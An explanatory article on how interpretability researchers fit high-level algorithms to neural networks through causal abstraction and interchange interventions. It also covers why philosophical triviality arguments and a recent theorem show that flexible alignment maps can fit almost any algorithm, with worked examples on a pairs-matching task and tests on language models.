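# Choosing Among High-Level Descriptions of a Neural Network: Explanation Versus Mapping

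## What it means to map a network onto a description, and what it means to explain it

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Each unit, or neuron, computes its activation by multiplying the activations of earlier units by weights, adding up the results and usually applying a simple function to the total. The values of all the internal activations at a given moment make up the network's state.

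Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the weights and arithmetic of a neural network already account for everything it does, but don't give people an understanding they could act on. People want a high-level description, meaning an account in coarser terms than single weights and activations, such as an algorithm with a handful of named variables. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such descriptions inside trained networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) summarize the field's working picture, in which training produces weights that implement algorithms and different parts of the network learn different steps.

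More than one description may fit the same network. How to choose among them depends on what it takes for a description to fit, and on whether fitting is enough to explain the network.

### The pairs task, an algorithm and a small network

Hierarchical equality, a task from comparative psychology, is an example small enough to check by hand. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a yes, because the objects match within each pair. A diamond and a square shown with a smiling face and a frowning face also get a yes, because the objects differ within each pair. If only one pair matches, the answer is no. The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version of the task in 1983. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, and some psychologists have argued that this requires a symbolic mind.

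An obvious algorithm uses three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The algorithm's inputs, A1, A2, A3 and A4, are each 0 or 1. The first gate computes B1 from A1 and A2, the second computes B2 from A3 and A4, and the third computes the answer C from B1 and B2.

An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. On the input (1,0,1,0) both pairs differ, so B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1. If we set B1 to 1, C becomes 0, although the inputs have not changed. We can use such interventions to learn what each variable does, in networks as well as in algorithms.

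Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built a thirteen-unit network by hand for this task. It has four inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four units and one output Y. Every unit after the inputs replaces a negative total with zero. The first hidden layer computes differences:

- H1 = max(0, X1 − X2) and H2 = max(0, X2 − X1)
- H3 = max(0, X3 − X4) and H4 = max(0, X4 − X3)

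Write P for H1 + H2 and Q for H3 + H4. With inputs of 0 and 1, P is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it differs, and Q does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer holds max(0, P − Q), max(0, Q − P), P and Q. The output adds the first two of these values and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

Y = max(0, |P − Q| − 0.99P − 0.99Q)

An output of zero means "same relation", and anything above zero means "different". The minus signs are needed because with +0.99 in place of −0.99, the output would be zero only when both pairs match, and the network would be wrong on every input where both pairs differ. A larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* also subtracts these terms.

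### Causal abstraction

The mapping from the network to the algorithm matches each input X to its A, the units H1 and H2 to B1, the units H3 and H4 to B2, and Y to C. It omits the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in the algorithm. It also translates the network's values into the algorithm's. B1 is 1 when H1 and H2 are equal, B2 is 1 when H3 and H4 are equal, and C is 1 when Y is zero or less.

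Now there are two routes from an intervention on the network to a result in the algorithm's terms. One can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the final state. Or one can translate the intervention first, carry it out on the algorithm and let that run. If both routes lead to the same result for every intervention that has a translation, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols:

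τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level system, the network, and H is the high-level description (not the hidden units). L_i is the network under an intervention i. Run gives the resulting values of all variables. The function τ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

The most common intervention is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, which gives a variable the value it would have had on another input. The input the network is processing is called the base, and the input that supplies the value is called the source. For example, the base could be (1,0,1,0) and the source (1,1,0,0), whose first pair matches. We then copy H1 and H2 from the source run into the base run and let the network finish.

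| | Base (1,0,1,0) | Source (1,1,0,0) | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Output Y | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C, read from Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, from the algorithm | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the base run, the total before the final cut-off is −1.98, so Y is 0. After the swap, the total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The algorithm gives the matching result, since with B1 forced to 1 and B2 still at 0, the relations differ and C is 0. Neither input produces the answer "different" by itself. The swap produces it by joining the first pair of one input to the second pair of the other, as expected if H1 and H2 play the role of B1.

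The rule for reading B1 needs a restriction. Suppose we force H1 and H2 both to 1, a state that no input of zeros and ones produces, while the second pair matches. The two units are equal, so by the rule we read B1 as "first pair matches", and the algorithm gives C = 1. But the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which we read as C = 0. The definition therefore lets τ and ω leave some states and interventions untranslated. Interchange interventions avoid this particular problem because they copy in only values that some input produces.

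Exact agreement is rare outside hand-built examples, so researchers usually report a score. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level description predicts. For B1 in the small network, 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources give 256 swaps, and the network's output agrees with the algorithm's in all of them. The score depends on the matching as well as on the network. If B1 is matched to H1 alone, the swap misses every pair of the form (0,1), since H1 is zero there, and agreement falls to 176 of the 256 swaps, about 69%, although the network's ordinary behaviour is unchanged.

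An average like that can hide differences between inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to evaluate statements of the form "(o1 and o2) or o3" and found an early site in it that scored about 0.78 as a carrier of the final answer. When they sorted the inputs by whether swaps between them worked, the group in which swaps worked consisted mostly of cases where "o1 and o2" was false. In those cases the answer is o3, so a site that tracks only o3 would look as if it held the answer.

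### Finding the map in a trained network

In the hand-built network, each of the algorithm's variables has its own units. Training rarely separates variables this cleanly. Suppose the network rotates its first hidden layer by 45 degrees before passing it on, replacing H1 and H3 with (H1 + H3)/√2 and (H3 − H1)/√2, and doing the same to H2 and H4. If the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the network's output is unchanged on every input.

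Swapping single units now fails. With the base and source from the table, the first mixed unit is about 1.41 in the base run and 0 in the source run. Copying the source value into the base run erases the layer's information about both pairs, and the output is "same". The mixed difference unit is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the output is again "same", whereas the algorithm predicts "different". If we undo the rotation, swap H1 and H2, and then rotate back, we get the correct output of 0.01.

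An alignment map is the function that re-expresses states so that parts of them line up with the algorithm's variables. In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed learning it with a method called distributed alignment search. The steps are as follows.

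1. Choose a high-level description, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions to set aside for each variable.
2. Run a base and a source input, and rotate both hidden states with the same adjustable matrix.
3. Copy the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare the network's output with the output that the algorithm gives under the matching intervention, and adjust the rotation to shrink the difference.

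The cycle repeats over many pairs of inputs. Training changes only the map, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The method tests one chosen site at a time, and *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to narrow down the location, notes that a search may require fitting maps at many sites.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a three-layer network trained to perfect accuracy on the pairs task. For the description with both relations as variables, the best learned rotation in the first layer reached an accuracy of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. Accuracy stayed near the chance level of 0.50, between 0.46 and 0.55, for a description whose only internal variable recorded the identity of the first object, even though an algorithm of that kind also solves the task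 perfectly.

The scores call for some caution because they come from the same data that trained the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. The researchers also applied the method to untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task. The search found nothing useful in small networks, but its accuracy rose above chance as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the input, because a large random network contains many accidental pathways for a rotation to find. A high score can therefore result partly from the search itself.

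The same procedure works on large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as which month comes six months after August. One swap replaces the starting month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October". If the map has found the right place, the model should answer "December", two months after October. Accuracy for swaps of the starting month was close to 100% just before a particular block in layer 18 and about 80 points lower just after it, which suggests that the block uses up the month in computing the answer.

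### Where fitting and explaining come apart

A high score shows that a description can be fitted to a network's states. An explanation should also give the reasons for the network's behaviour and let us predict what it will do next. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in roughly this way, as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

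A single study can provide both a mapping and an explanation. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers month questions by ordinary addition rather than by counting around a twelve-month clock. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They read off the intermediate sum by copying it into a plain addition problem. When they did this for month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the correct sum (here 30) still appeared 63% of the time. Many of the errors therefore arise when the model converts the sum back to a month, so the study also explains why the model fails.

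At the other extreme, a description can fit perfectly and explain nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit, a part of a network thought to produce a given behaviour, is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A copy of the circuit passes every test of causal abstraction without making the behaviour any easier to understand.

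The harder cases lie in between. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the pairs task. One component, D1, compares the first pair. Another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No component compares the second pair separately, and D1 has no influence on the output. Re-expressing the circuit's states still recovers the three-gate algorithm. D1 serves as B1, and B2 is defined as 1 when D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. On (1,0,1,0), D1 is 0 and D2 is 1, so B2 is 0, which is correct, as it is for every other input. The interventions also match, but they are peculiar. Setting B1 to 0 means fixing D1 at 0 and rewiring D2 so that it computes whether the last two inputs differ.

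The three philosophers are inclined to say that the circuit implements, or carries out, the algorithm. On their account, a system implements a computation when the computation is a causal abstraction of the system under some permitted re-expression of the system's states. They add that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much, and they think the common feeling that this circuit does not "really" run the algorithm comes from intuitions about good explanation.

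Something similar happens in a trained model. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, and a natural guess is that it keeps a variable for whether the units digits carry a one. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) learned a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation and found a place where swapping this supposed variable changed the tens digit largely as expected under that guess. When they deleted the two dimensions that the map had picked out, the model still got 98.8% right. The tiny drop is strong evidence that the swaps changed the answer through directions the model hardly uses for addition, though it is not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account.

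This can happen for two reasons. First, the map may perform part of the computation itself, as in the second circuit, where the map rather than any component compares the second pair. With no limits on the map, nearly any algorithm can fit nearly any network. Second, the test covers only the inputs on which someone ran it, but people usually want to know about untested inputs, or about the network after further training. Suppose a network that handles shapes and faces is now given arrows pointing up and down. If it has a component that compares any two objects, and the arrows reach that component in the right form, we can use the three-gate algorithm to predict that it will succeed. If the comparison exists only in a map fitted to shapes and faces, the same algorithm with the same perfect score gives little reason to predict either success or failure. When several descriptions all pass the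 test, their scores give no basis for choosing among them, and it remains to be seen whether their merits as explanations do.

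## The philosophical argument that mappings come too cheaply

Philosophers met this problem decades before anyone looked for algorithms inside trained networks, while debating whether the mind is a computation. If it is, there must be a fact about which computations a brain carries out, and that requires a definition of implementation that applies to brains but not to stones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces one of the earliest definitions of physical computation, the simple mapping account, to papers that Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. Under this account, we sort a system's physical states into groups and pair each group with a state of the computation. The system implements the computation if, for every step from a computational state m1 to a state m2, a system in the group paired with m1 moves into the group paired with m2. The account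 doesn't restrict how we group the physical states.

### A clock as a two-state machine

A digital clock shows 12:00, 12:01, 12:02 and 12:03. Two simple machines, the flipper and the latch, each have two states, A and B, take no input and start in A. The flipper always changes to the other state. The latch moves from A to B and stays there.

| Clock reading | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
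| Flipper | A | B | A | B |
| Latch | A | B | B | B |

To make the clock implement the flipper, we write down the flipper's run and copy its letters under the clock's readings. This puts 12:00 and 12:02 in group A, and 12:01 and 12:03 in group B. During these four minutes, the readings alternate between A and B as the flipper does, so the mapping passes. To make the clock implement the latch, we change only the grouping, putting 12:00 in A and all the later readings in B. We needed each machine's run before we could write its mapping, and the clock supplied only four distinguishable moments. If the machine were computing the digits of pi, we would have to work out the digits ourselves before we could map them to the clock, so the clock would save us no work.

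In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam turned this trick into a theorem about ordinary objects. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the proof. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each. Radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every ordinary object, so Putnam reasoned that none is ever in exactly the same total physical state twice. If we divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven intervals, a rock passes through seven distinct states. To get the run ABABABA, we define A as "the first, third, fifth or seventh state" and B as "the second, fourth or sixth state". The same method works for any finite-state automaton without inputs.

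Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made the same point about the wall behind him. Some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as WordStar, an early word processor, so by the textbook definition the wall is running WordStar. Searle repeated the argument in a 1992 book. He granted that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, but thought this beside the point. He argued that zeros and ones are not physical features like mass, and that a state counts as a symbol only because somebody treats it as one.

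Implementation is harder to trivialize for systems with inputs and outputs, because an object such as a rock doesn't produce the required outputs. Here Putnam claimed only that a system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers illustrates how much this still allows with two devices. One outputs zero whatever it receives, and the other tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way. On Putnam's argument, anything that implements the first also implements the second. This weaker claim is the one that matters for neural networks, because people agree on what a network outputs and dispute only what happens between input and output.

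If the claim were right, many ordinary explanations would fail. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* gives the example of a laptop whose sorting time grows with the square of the length of the list. We might explain this by saying that the laptop runs selection sort and that mergesort would have scaled better. But that explanation fails if the laptop also implements mergesort, as the claim implies.

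### What would have happened on other inputs

Chalmers objected that a mapping must cover what would have happened as well as what did. A rock at a given temperature may warm in the morning sun but cool in the evening, so its temperature doesn't reliably determine what it does next. A machine may also have states that a given run never visits. A resetter, for example, moves from B to A and then stays in A. If it starts in A, it produces AAAA, so no clock reading corresponds to B, and the mapping doesn't specify what the system would do from B.

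Chalmers then showed that a clock and a dial are enough to meet both demands. A clock is already reliable, and a dial stays wherever someone sets it. If the dial is actually at 1, we can still map 12:00 with the dial at 2 to state B, and all later times with the dial at 2 to state A. Had someone turned the dial to 2 at the start, the system would have begun in B and moved to A, just as the resetter does. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

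To handle inputs, the device also needs an input memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a written list of everything received so far. Each list determines which state the automaton would have reached, so we pair the list with that state. With a dial and a list, the device that always outputs zero therefore implements the prime tester even by the stricter standard. Chalmers found this counterintuitive but accepted it for automata of this kind.

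The demand that a mapping support counterfactuals also applies to neural networks. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker result against Chalmers, that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. This result matters little for a network, because we can restart it on any input and set its activations as we like. Interchange interventions test what would have happened, and a mapping copied from a single run would fail them.

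Input memories are a more serious worry, because a layer can act as one. The first hidden layer of the hand-built network for the pairs task doesn't, because it turns the 16 possible inputs into only 9 states. For example, (0,0) and (1,1) look the same once the network has taken differences, so no grouping of the states could recover what the first object was. But if a layer gave all 16 inputs different states, some grouping of them would yield any variable defined on the inputs. Reading a variable off is easier than intervening on it, but a 2025 theorem covers interventions as well, for networks whose layers keep different states roughly distinct. Geiger and colleagues describe this theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

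### Separate parts for separate variables

Chalmers's own remedy was to give a computation's states internal structure. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components, like the squares on a tape, and every component has its own rule for changing. To implement one, a system must store each component in a distinct physical region, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. In the pairs task, B1 and B2 must therefore be in different regions, so that we can change one without changing the other, and a single list of past inputs is no longer enough.

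One can still cheat by giving every component a full record of all the others. With three components, the system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers concluded that no realistic system could satisfy his definition this way. He admitted that the giant systems would still satisfy it, though they shouldn't, and he left fixing this to future work. He also worried that requiring distinct regions might be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place.

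The second worry is more pressing for neural networks. Training tends to spread several variables over the same neurons, which is why the trained network for the pairs task fitted its algorithm well only after a rotation. If we insist that variables occupy distinct regions, we have to deny that this network runs the three-gate algorithm, but without that condition we lose most of the protection against trivial mappings. Chalmers himself showed that if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system can determine each component, the requirement for implementation reduces to the one for automata without parts.

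It is not enough to require that we can set each variable without disturbing the others, wherever it is located. Geiger and colleagues point out that any one-to-one re-expression of a network's states comes with operations that are modular in this sense, including operations that rewire part of the network. It was the requirement that variables be separate in space that excluded the unwanted mappings. The explosion in size does not help much either, since a network passes each input through a fixed number of layers, and a real-valued activation can in principle encode any amount of information.

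Other philosophers have tried to restrict the grouping directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's objection that Putnam picks the computation first and then groups the object's states to fit it. Copeland wants the labels fixed beforehand, so that the computation has to predict the object's later states. His objection applies rather well to distributed alignment search, which also starts with an algorithm and then trains a map to fit it. A fair equivalent of fixing the labels would be to freeze the map and test it on inputs not used to train it.

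Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini propose a different restriction. The physical states we pair with one computational state must all be equally informative about the computation's course, and no more informative than the computational state itself. The clock fails because we can tell from a reading of 12:02, but not from "A", that the flipper is at its third step. But if the course includes earlier steps, the condition also excludes the hand-built network, where H1 = 1 implies that the first input was 1 and the second 0, while B1 = 0 implies only that they differed. The condition is too strict to use here because it rejects such a clear case.

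### Meaning and function

Semantic accounts treat a state as computational only if it represents something. This excludes the rock if its temperatures represent nothing. In a language model, people supply the meaning of the input and output text, but the disputed variables lie between the two.

Geiger and colleagues say that an internal state represents a property when the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Whether the third condition is met depends on which description of the network we choose. Suppose a network follows the three-gate algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. A slightly more complicated algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network has made no mistake. We can call the exception an error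 only if we already prefer the simpler description, which fits less well. So we can't use representation to decide which description to prefer, at least where a state gets its meaning from its causal role.

The mechanistic account, which Piccinini developed, defines computation without appealing to representation. It says that a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process states by rules that are sensitive only to certain differences between those states, whatever the material. Rocks have no functions, so on this account they don't compute. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects that the account still counts a cylinder lock as computing, because the lock's function is to respond only to the heights along a key, whatever the key's metal or colour. Requiring rules that are abstract by definition, as a program's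 are, would exclude the lock, but it would also exclude every brain, because brains don't come with such definitions.

A neural network falls on both sides of Maley's dilemma. Its arithmetic is abstract by definition, and almost everyone would agree that it computes. The high-level algorithm isn't given by definition, so researchers have to discover it, much as they would in a brain. Training arguably gives the whole network a function, but it doesn't follow that some direction in a middle layer has the function of storing B1. Semantic and mechanistic accounts may distinguish computers from rocks, but they give little help in choosing between two algorithms for the same computer.

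### Ways of regarding a system

Chalmers answered Searle that implementation is objective even though most systems implement more than one automaton. An observer may choose which description to use, but not whether it is accurate. Curtis-Trudel gives an example without strange groupings. A circuit outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, and OR if those meanings are swapped. Shagrir goes further and argues that one system may implement different complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton were enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Excluding the rock therefore still leaves interpretability researchers with the smaller problem that one system can have several accurate descriptions.

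Curtis-Trudel would accept that even the rock computes. On this view, a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups physical states and assigns each group a mathematical value. The view is modelled on Gottlob Frege's remark that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say whether we are counting cards or packs. Nobody concludes from this that counting is trivial. Likewise, once the labelling scheme is fixed, whether a circuit computes AND is a factual question, and it may turn out that the circuit does not.

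Fixing the map works for circuits because engineers chose the voltages, and for brains because anatomy and behaviour narrow the options. With a fixed map, a claim about a trained network's algorithm can also turn out to be false. But no engineer chose labels for the hidden layers, and being able to read and set every activation doesn't supply them. Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is an informative general rule for choosing a labelling scheme, though there is some reason to prefer one that predicts accurately in a wider range of situations, including new ones. The reply therefore applies to trained networks too, but choosing between algorithms becomes a matter of choosing between labelling schemes.

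Paul Schweizer also keeps the simple mapping account, but holds that the triviality argument against the computational theory of mind is invalid anyway. The argument needs the premise that implementing the program underlying human thought is sufficient for having a mind. Schweizer rejects that premise, so he can grant that a bucket of water implements the program without concluding that the bucket has a mind. In his view, a science of the mind starts from abilities such as conversation and looks for a computation that matches the causal path from real inputs to real outputs. The bucket has no such abilities to explain, so its mapping doesn't count against the theory.

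That requirement rules out the bucket but not a language model, which does hold conversations. It also may not help us choose between two rival algorithms for how Llama adds numbers, since Llama really does add and both algorithms may give the right sums. Schweizer also requires the computation to follow the causal path inside the system and predict its internal states. This second requirement does apply to networks and rules out mappings that ignore the mechanism, but Schweizer sees no reason to expect that only one mapping will remain.

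## A proof that flexible mappings fit any algorithm, and its tests

The mappings of Putnam and Searle covered only what a system happened to do, and interventions were supposed to rule such mappings out. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions don't do this if the alignment map can take any form. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The researchers then trained flexible maps on actual networks and got high scores even when the weights were random.

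### What the theorem says

The theorem concerns alignment maps in which each layer has its own function, which re-expresses the layer's activations as an equal number of new coordinates. The function can be arbitrarily complicated as long as it is reversible, meaning that every set of coordinates translates back into exactly one set of activations. Each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates, and interchange interventions swap those coordinates.

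The map can't change the network's input, and it must take the output with the highest probability as the network's answer. The theorem allows only interchange interventions, though these may copy values from earlier interventions. Distributed alignment search applies the same test, except that here any reversible function can replace the rotation.

The five assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of finite strings of text and of digital images.
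2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs produce two different states at every layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit to itself, the units come in the same order as the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
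5. The network solves the task, giving the right answer on every input.

The fifth assumption limits what "every algorithm" means. The map doesn't change the inputs or how the outputs are read, so a fitting algorithm must give the same answers as the network when nobody intervenes. If a network adds whole numbers perfectly, then by the theorem an algorithm that adds digit by digit fits it, as does one that counts up from the first number, but an algorithm for multiplication doesn't. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because every network computes some function of its inputs. Even if a network makes mistakes, we can define its task as producing exactly the outputs it gives, and the theorem then covers every algorithm for that task.

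The second assumption needs the most defence. The hand-built network for the pairs task violates it, since its first hidden layer maps some different inputs to the same activations. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, Sutter and colleagues proved that the assumption holds with probability one while the weights are still random. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it still holds after ordinary training.

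Nikolaou and colleagues' argument starts with the distance between the states that two different prompts produce. This distance varies very smoothly with the weights, and a function that smooth is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore miss the thin set with probability one, and the steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, don't move them onto it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts that shared a state. In another test, they recovered exact prompts from a layer's states by trying one word piece after another until the state matched.

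Both proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. The main theorem's construction depends on this exactness because it encodes the identity of the whole input in a single coordinate. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, far fewer than the number of possible ten-word prompts. A literal version of the map could therefore work for only a limited set of inputs, though that set could easily include every input in an experiment.

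The third assumption also has known exceptions. A language model with a large vocabulary may contain words that can never be its top prediction, whatever the state of its last layer. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that found such words to be possible in theory but rare in practice.

### How the proof builds the map

A network for the pairs task might have a three-unit layer that gives each of the 16 inputs a different state. We can number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary, so (1,0,1,0) is 10 and (1,1,0,0) is 12. The map rewrites the state for input 10 as the coordinates (10, 10, 10) and the state for input 12 as (12, 12, 12), so every coordinate identifies the whole input. The first coordinate stands for B1, the second for B2, and the third is spare.

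A lookup table can give the value of B1 for each input number, but interventions have to work too. If the base is 10 and the source is 12, replacing the base's B1 coordinate with the source's gives (12, 10, 10). No input produces this combination, since the three numbers always agree in an ordinary run. The map can therefore translate it back into any state that it hasn't already used.

The proof chooses that state based on the required answer. With the same base and source as in the earlier example of the hand-built network, the three-gate algorithm again predicts "different". By the third assumption, some state of the layer makes the network answer "different", and because networks respond smoothly to small changes, so do infinitely many nearby states. The map uses one of these that is not already taken, so the swap gives the predicted answer.

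A rival algorithm whose only internal variable records the first object fits the same layer in the same way. It needs only the first of the three coordinates.

| | Three-gate algorithm | First-object algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the 12 | The first pair matches | The first object is 1 |
| Read from the 10s | The second pair differs | The other objects are 0, 1 and 0 |
| Predicted answer | "Different" | "Same" |
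| State chosen for (12, 10, 10) | Any unused state that leads to "different" | Any unused state that leads to "same" |

The two algorithms make opposite predictions about the same swap, and each prediction comes true under its own map.

For deeper networks, the proof repeats this construction one layer at a time. It needs the spare coordinate because no swap changes it, so it carries the record of the base input and any earlier swaps to the next layer. Because the inputs are countable, there are more real numbers than inputs, which leaves enough distinct values for every coordinate and enough unused states for every swap. A final step extends the map to the states that no input or swap reaches.

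The match between the algorithm and the network comes almost entirely from the map. Building the map requires already knowing what the algorithm would answer after every swap and which of the network's states lead to which answers. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the details of known cases so closely that the result gives no information about new ones.

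Geiger and colleagues suggest reading the proof more positively, as a recipe for controlling the network. For any suitable algorithm, it specifies manipulations that make the network respond as the algorithm would. They liken it to results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, which infer from a system's successful behaviour that it must have a matching internal structure. The control is real but easy to get, since anyone who knows which states lead to "different" can produce that answer by setting one of those states directly, without mentioning B1.

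### Tests on small networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the original experiments on the pairs task with three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons unchanged and searched for the best group of them. The linear map is essentially the rotation used in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network. Each step adds a function of one half of the state to the other half, so subtraction can undo it. Adding layers or units makes this map more flexible.

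Each object in this version of the task is a list of four numbers, and the network has three hidden layers of 16 units. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was above 99%. The researchers trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and scored it on 10,000 new ones.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the three-gate algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much less well, as in the earlier study. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The linear results suggest that the network works out the two relations early and has merged them by the third layer, but the non-linear results give no evidence of this.

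The tests also included networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most flexible map still reached more than 80% accuracy on the first layer in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50%. Simpler maps did worse on the random network and improved gradually as the network trained.

A second task lets us compare the maps with a known answer. The network receives three pairs of objects and should output "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs matches. One algorithm first checks "left and middle both match" and "middle and right both match", then joins the results with "or". Another checks "middle matches" and "left or right matches", then joins the results with "and". The two algorithms always give the same answer, just as ab + bc equals b(a + c), but they have different internal variables.

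Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in particular units of its second layer, by making swaps during training and correcting the weights when the result was wrong. A linear map then gave the first algorithm a perfect score in that layer and the second about 0.75. They trained another network to use the second algorithm, and the linear map gave that algorithm a perfect score and the first about 0.65. The non-linear map scored both algorithms at or near 1.00 in both networks. This is the clearest of their results because they had decided beforehand which variables each network would store, and the non-linear map's scores still did not show which algorithm each network had been trained to use.

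### Tests on language models

The larger tests used indirect object identification. This task became a standard example in interpretability after Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, an early language model. A short story introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana", the indirect object. If the story ends with "Juana gave it to", the answer is "Kristi".

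The algorithm under test has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. If the first name is A and the second is B, a story has the pattern ABBA when B does the giving and ABAB when A does. The algorithm answers A for ABBA and B for ABAB. Copying the variable from an ABAB story into an ABBA story should therefore change the answer from A to B. Guessing between the two names gives about 50% accuracy.

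The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released copies saved during training. The four models had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters (essentially weights), and only the two larger ones learned the task. In each model, the researchers applied the map to a middle layer and set aside half of the layer's coordinates for the single variable.

With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted the randomly initialised models of all four sizes almost perfectly. It also fitted the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, but less accurately, which is odd because training never taught these models the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the states of small models bunch together late in training, making the information in them harder to extract.

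They tested the maps on the largest model at different stages of training. The model began to master the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, even before training began. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and the linear map was nearly perfect only on the fully trained model. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did.

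A perfect score from a model that can't do the task is consistent with the theorem, because the proof uses the fifth assumption only to get the right answer in runs without a swap. After a swap between two different inputs, the map can send the network to any state that gives the desired answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy counts only the runs with swaps, so it can be perfect for a network that fails every ordinary question. This alone is a good reason to report the network's plain accuracy too, but the two trained networks with known variables show that a flexible map can mislead even when plain accuracy is near 100%.

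### Where the flexible maps failed

The theorem also covers the first-object algorithm if the network meets the assumptions, but the algorithm's accuracy stayed around 50% on the trained network with all three kinds of map. Even on the swaps used for training, the non-linear map reached at most 55%. When the researchers cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, the map reached more than 99% on those, which suggests that it could memorize a small set but lacked the capacity for a large one.

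They also checked whether the network had lost the information about the first object. Among 1.28 million random inputs, no two produced the same state, and nine further repetitions gave the same result. But the states had moved very close together. The smallest observed distance between two inputs fell from about 0.085 before the first layer to 0.0003 in the third. Inputs that differed in at least one of the two relations stayed at least about 0.015 apart in the third layer. The network keeps the identity of the objects but makes it hard to recover, while the two relations remain easy to tell apart.

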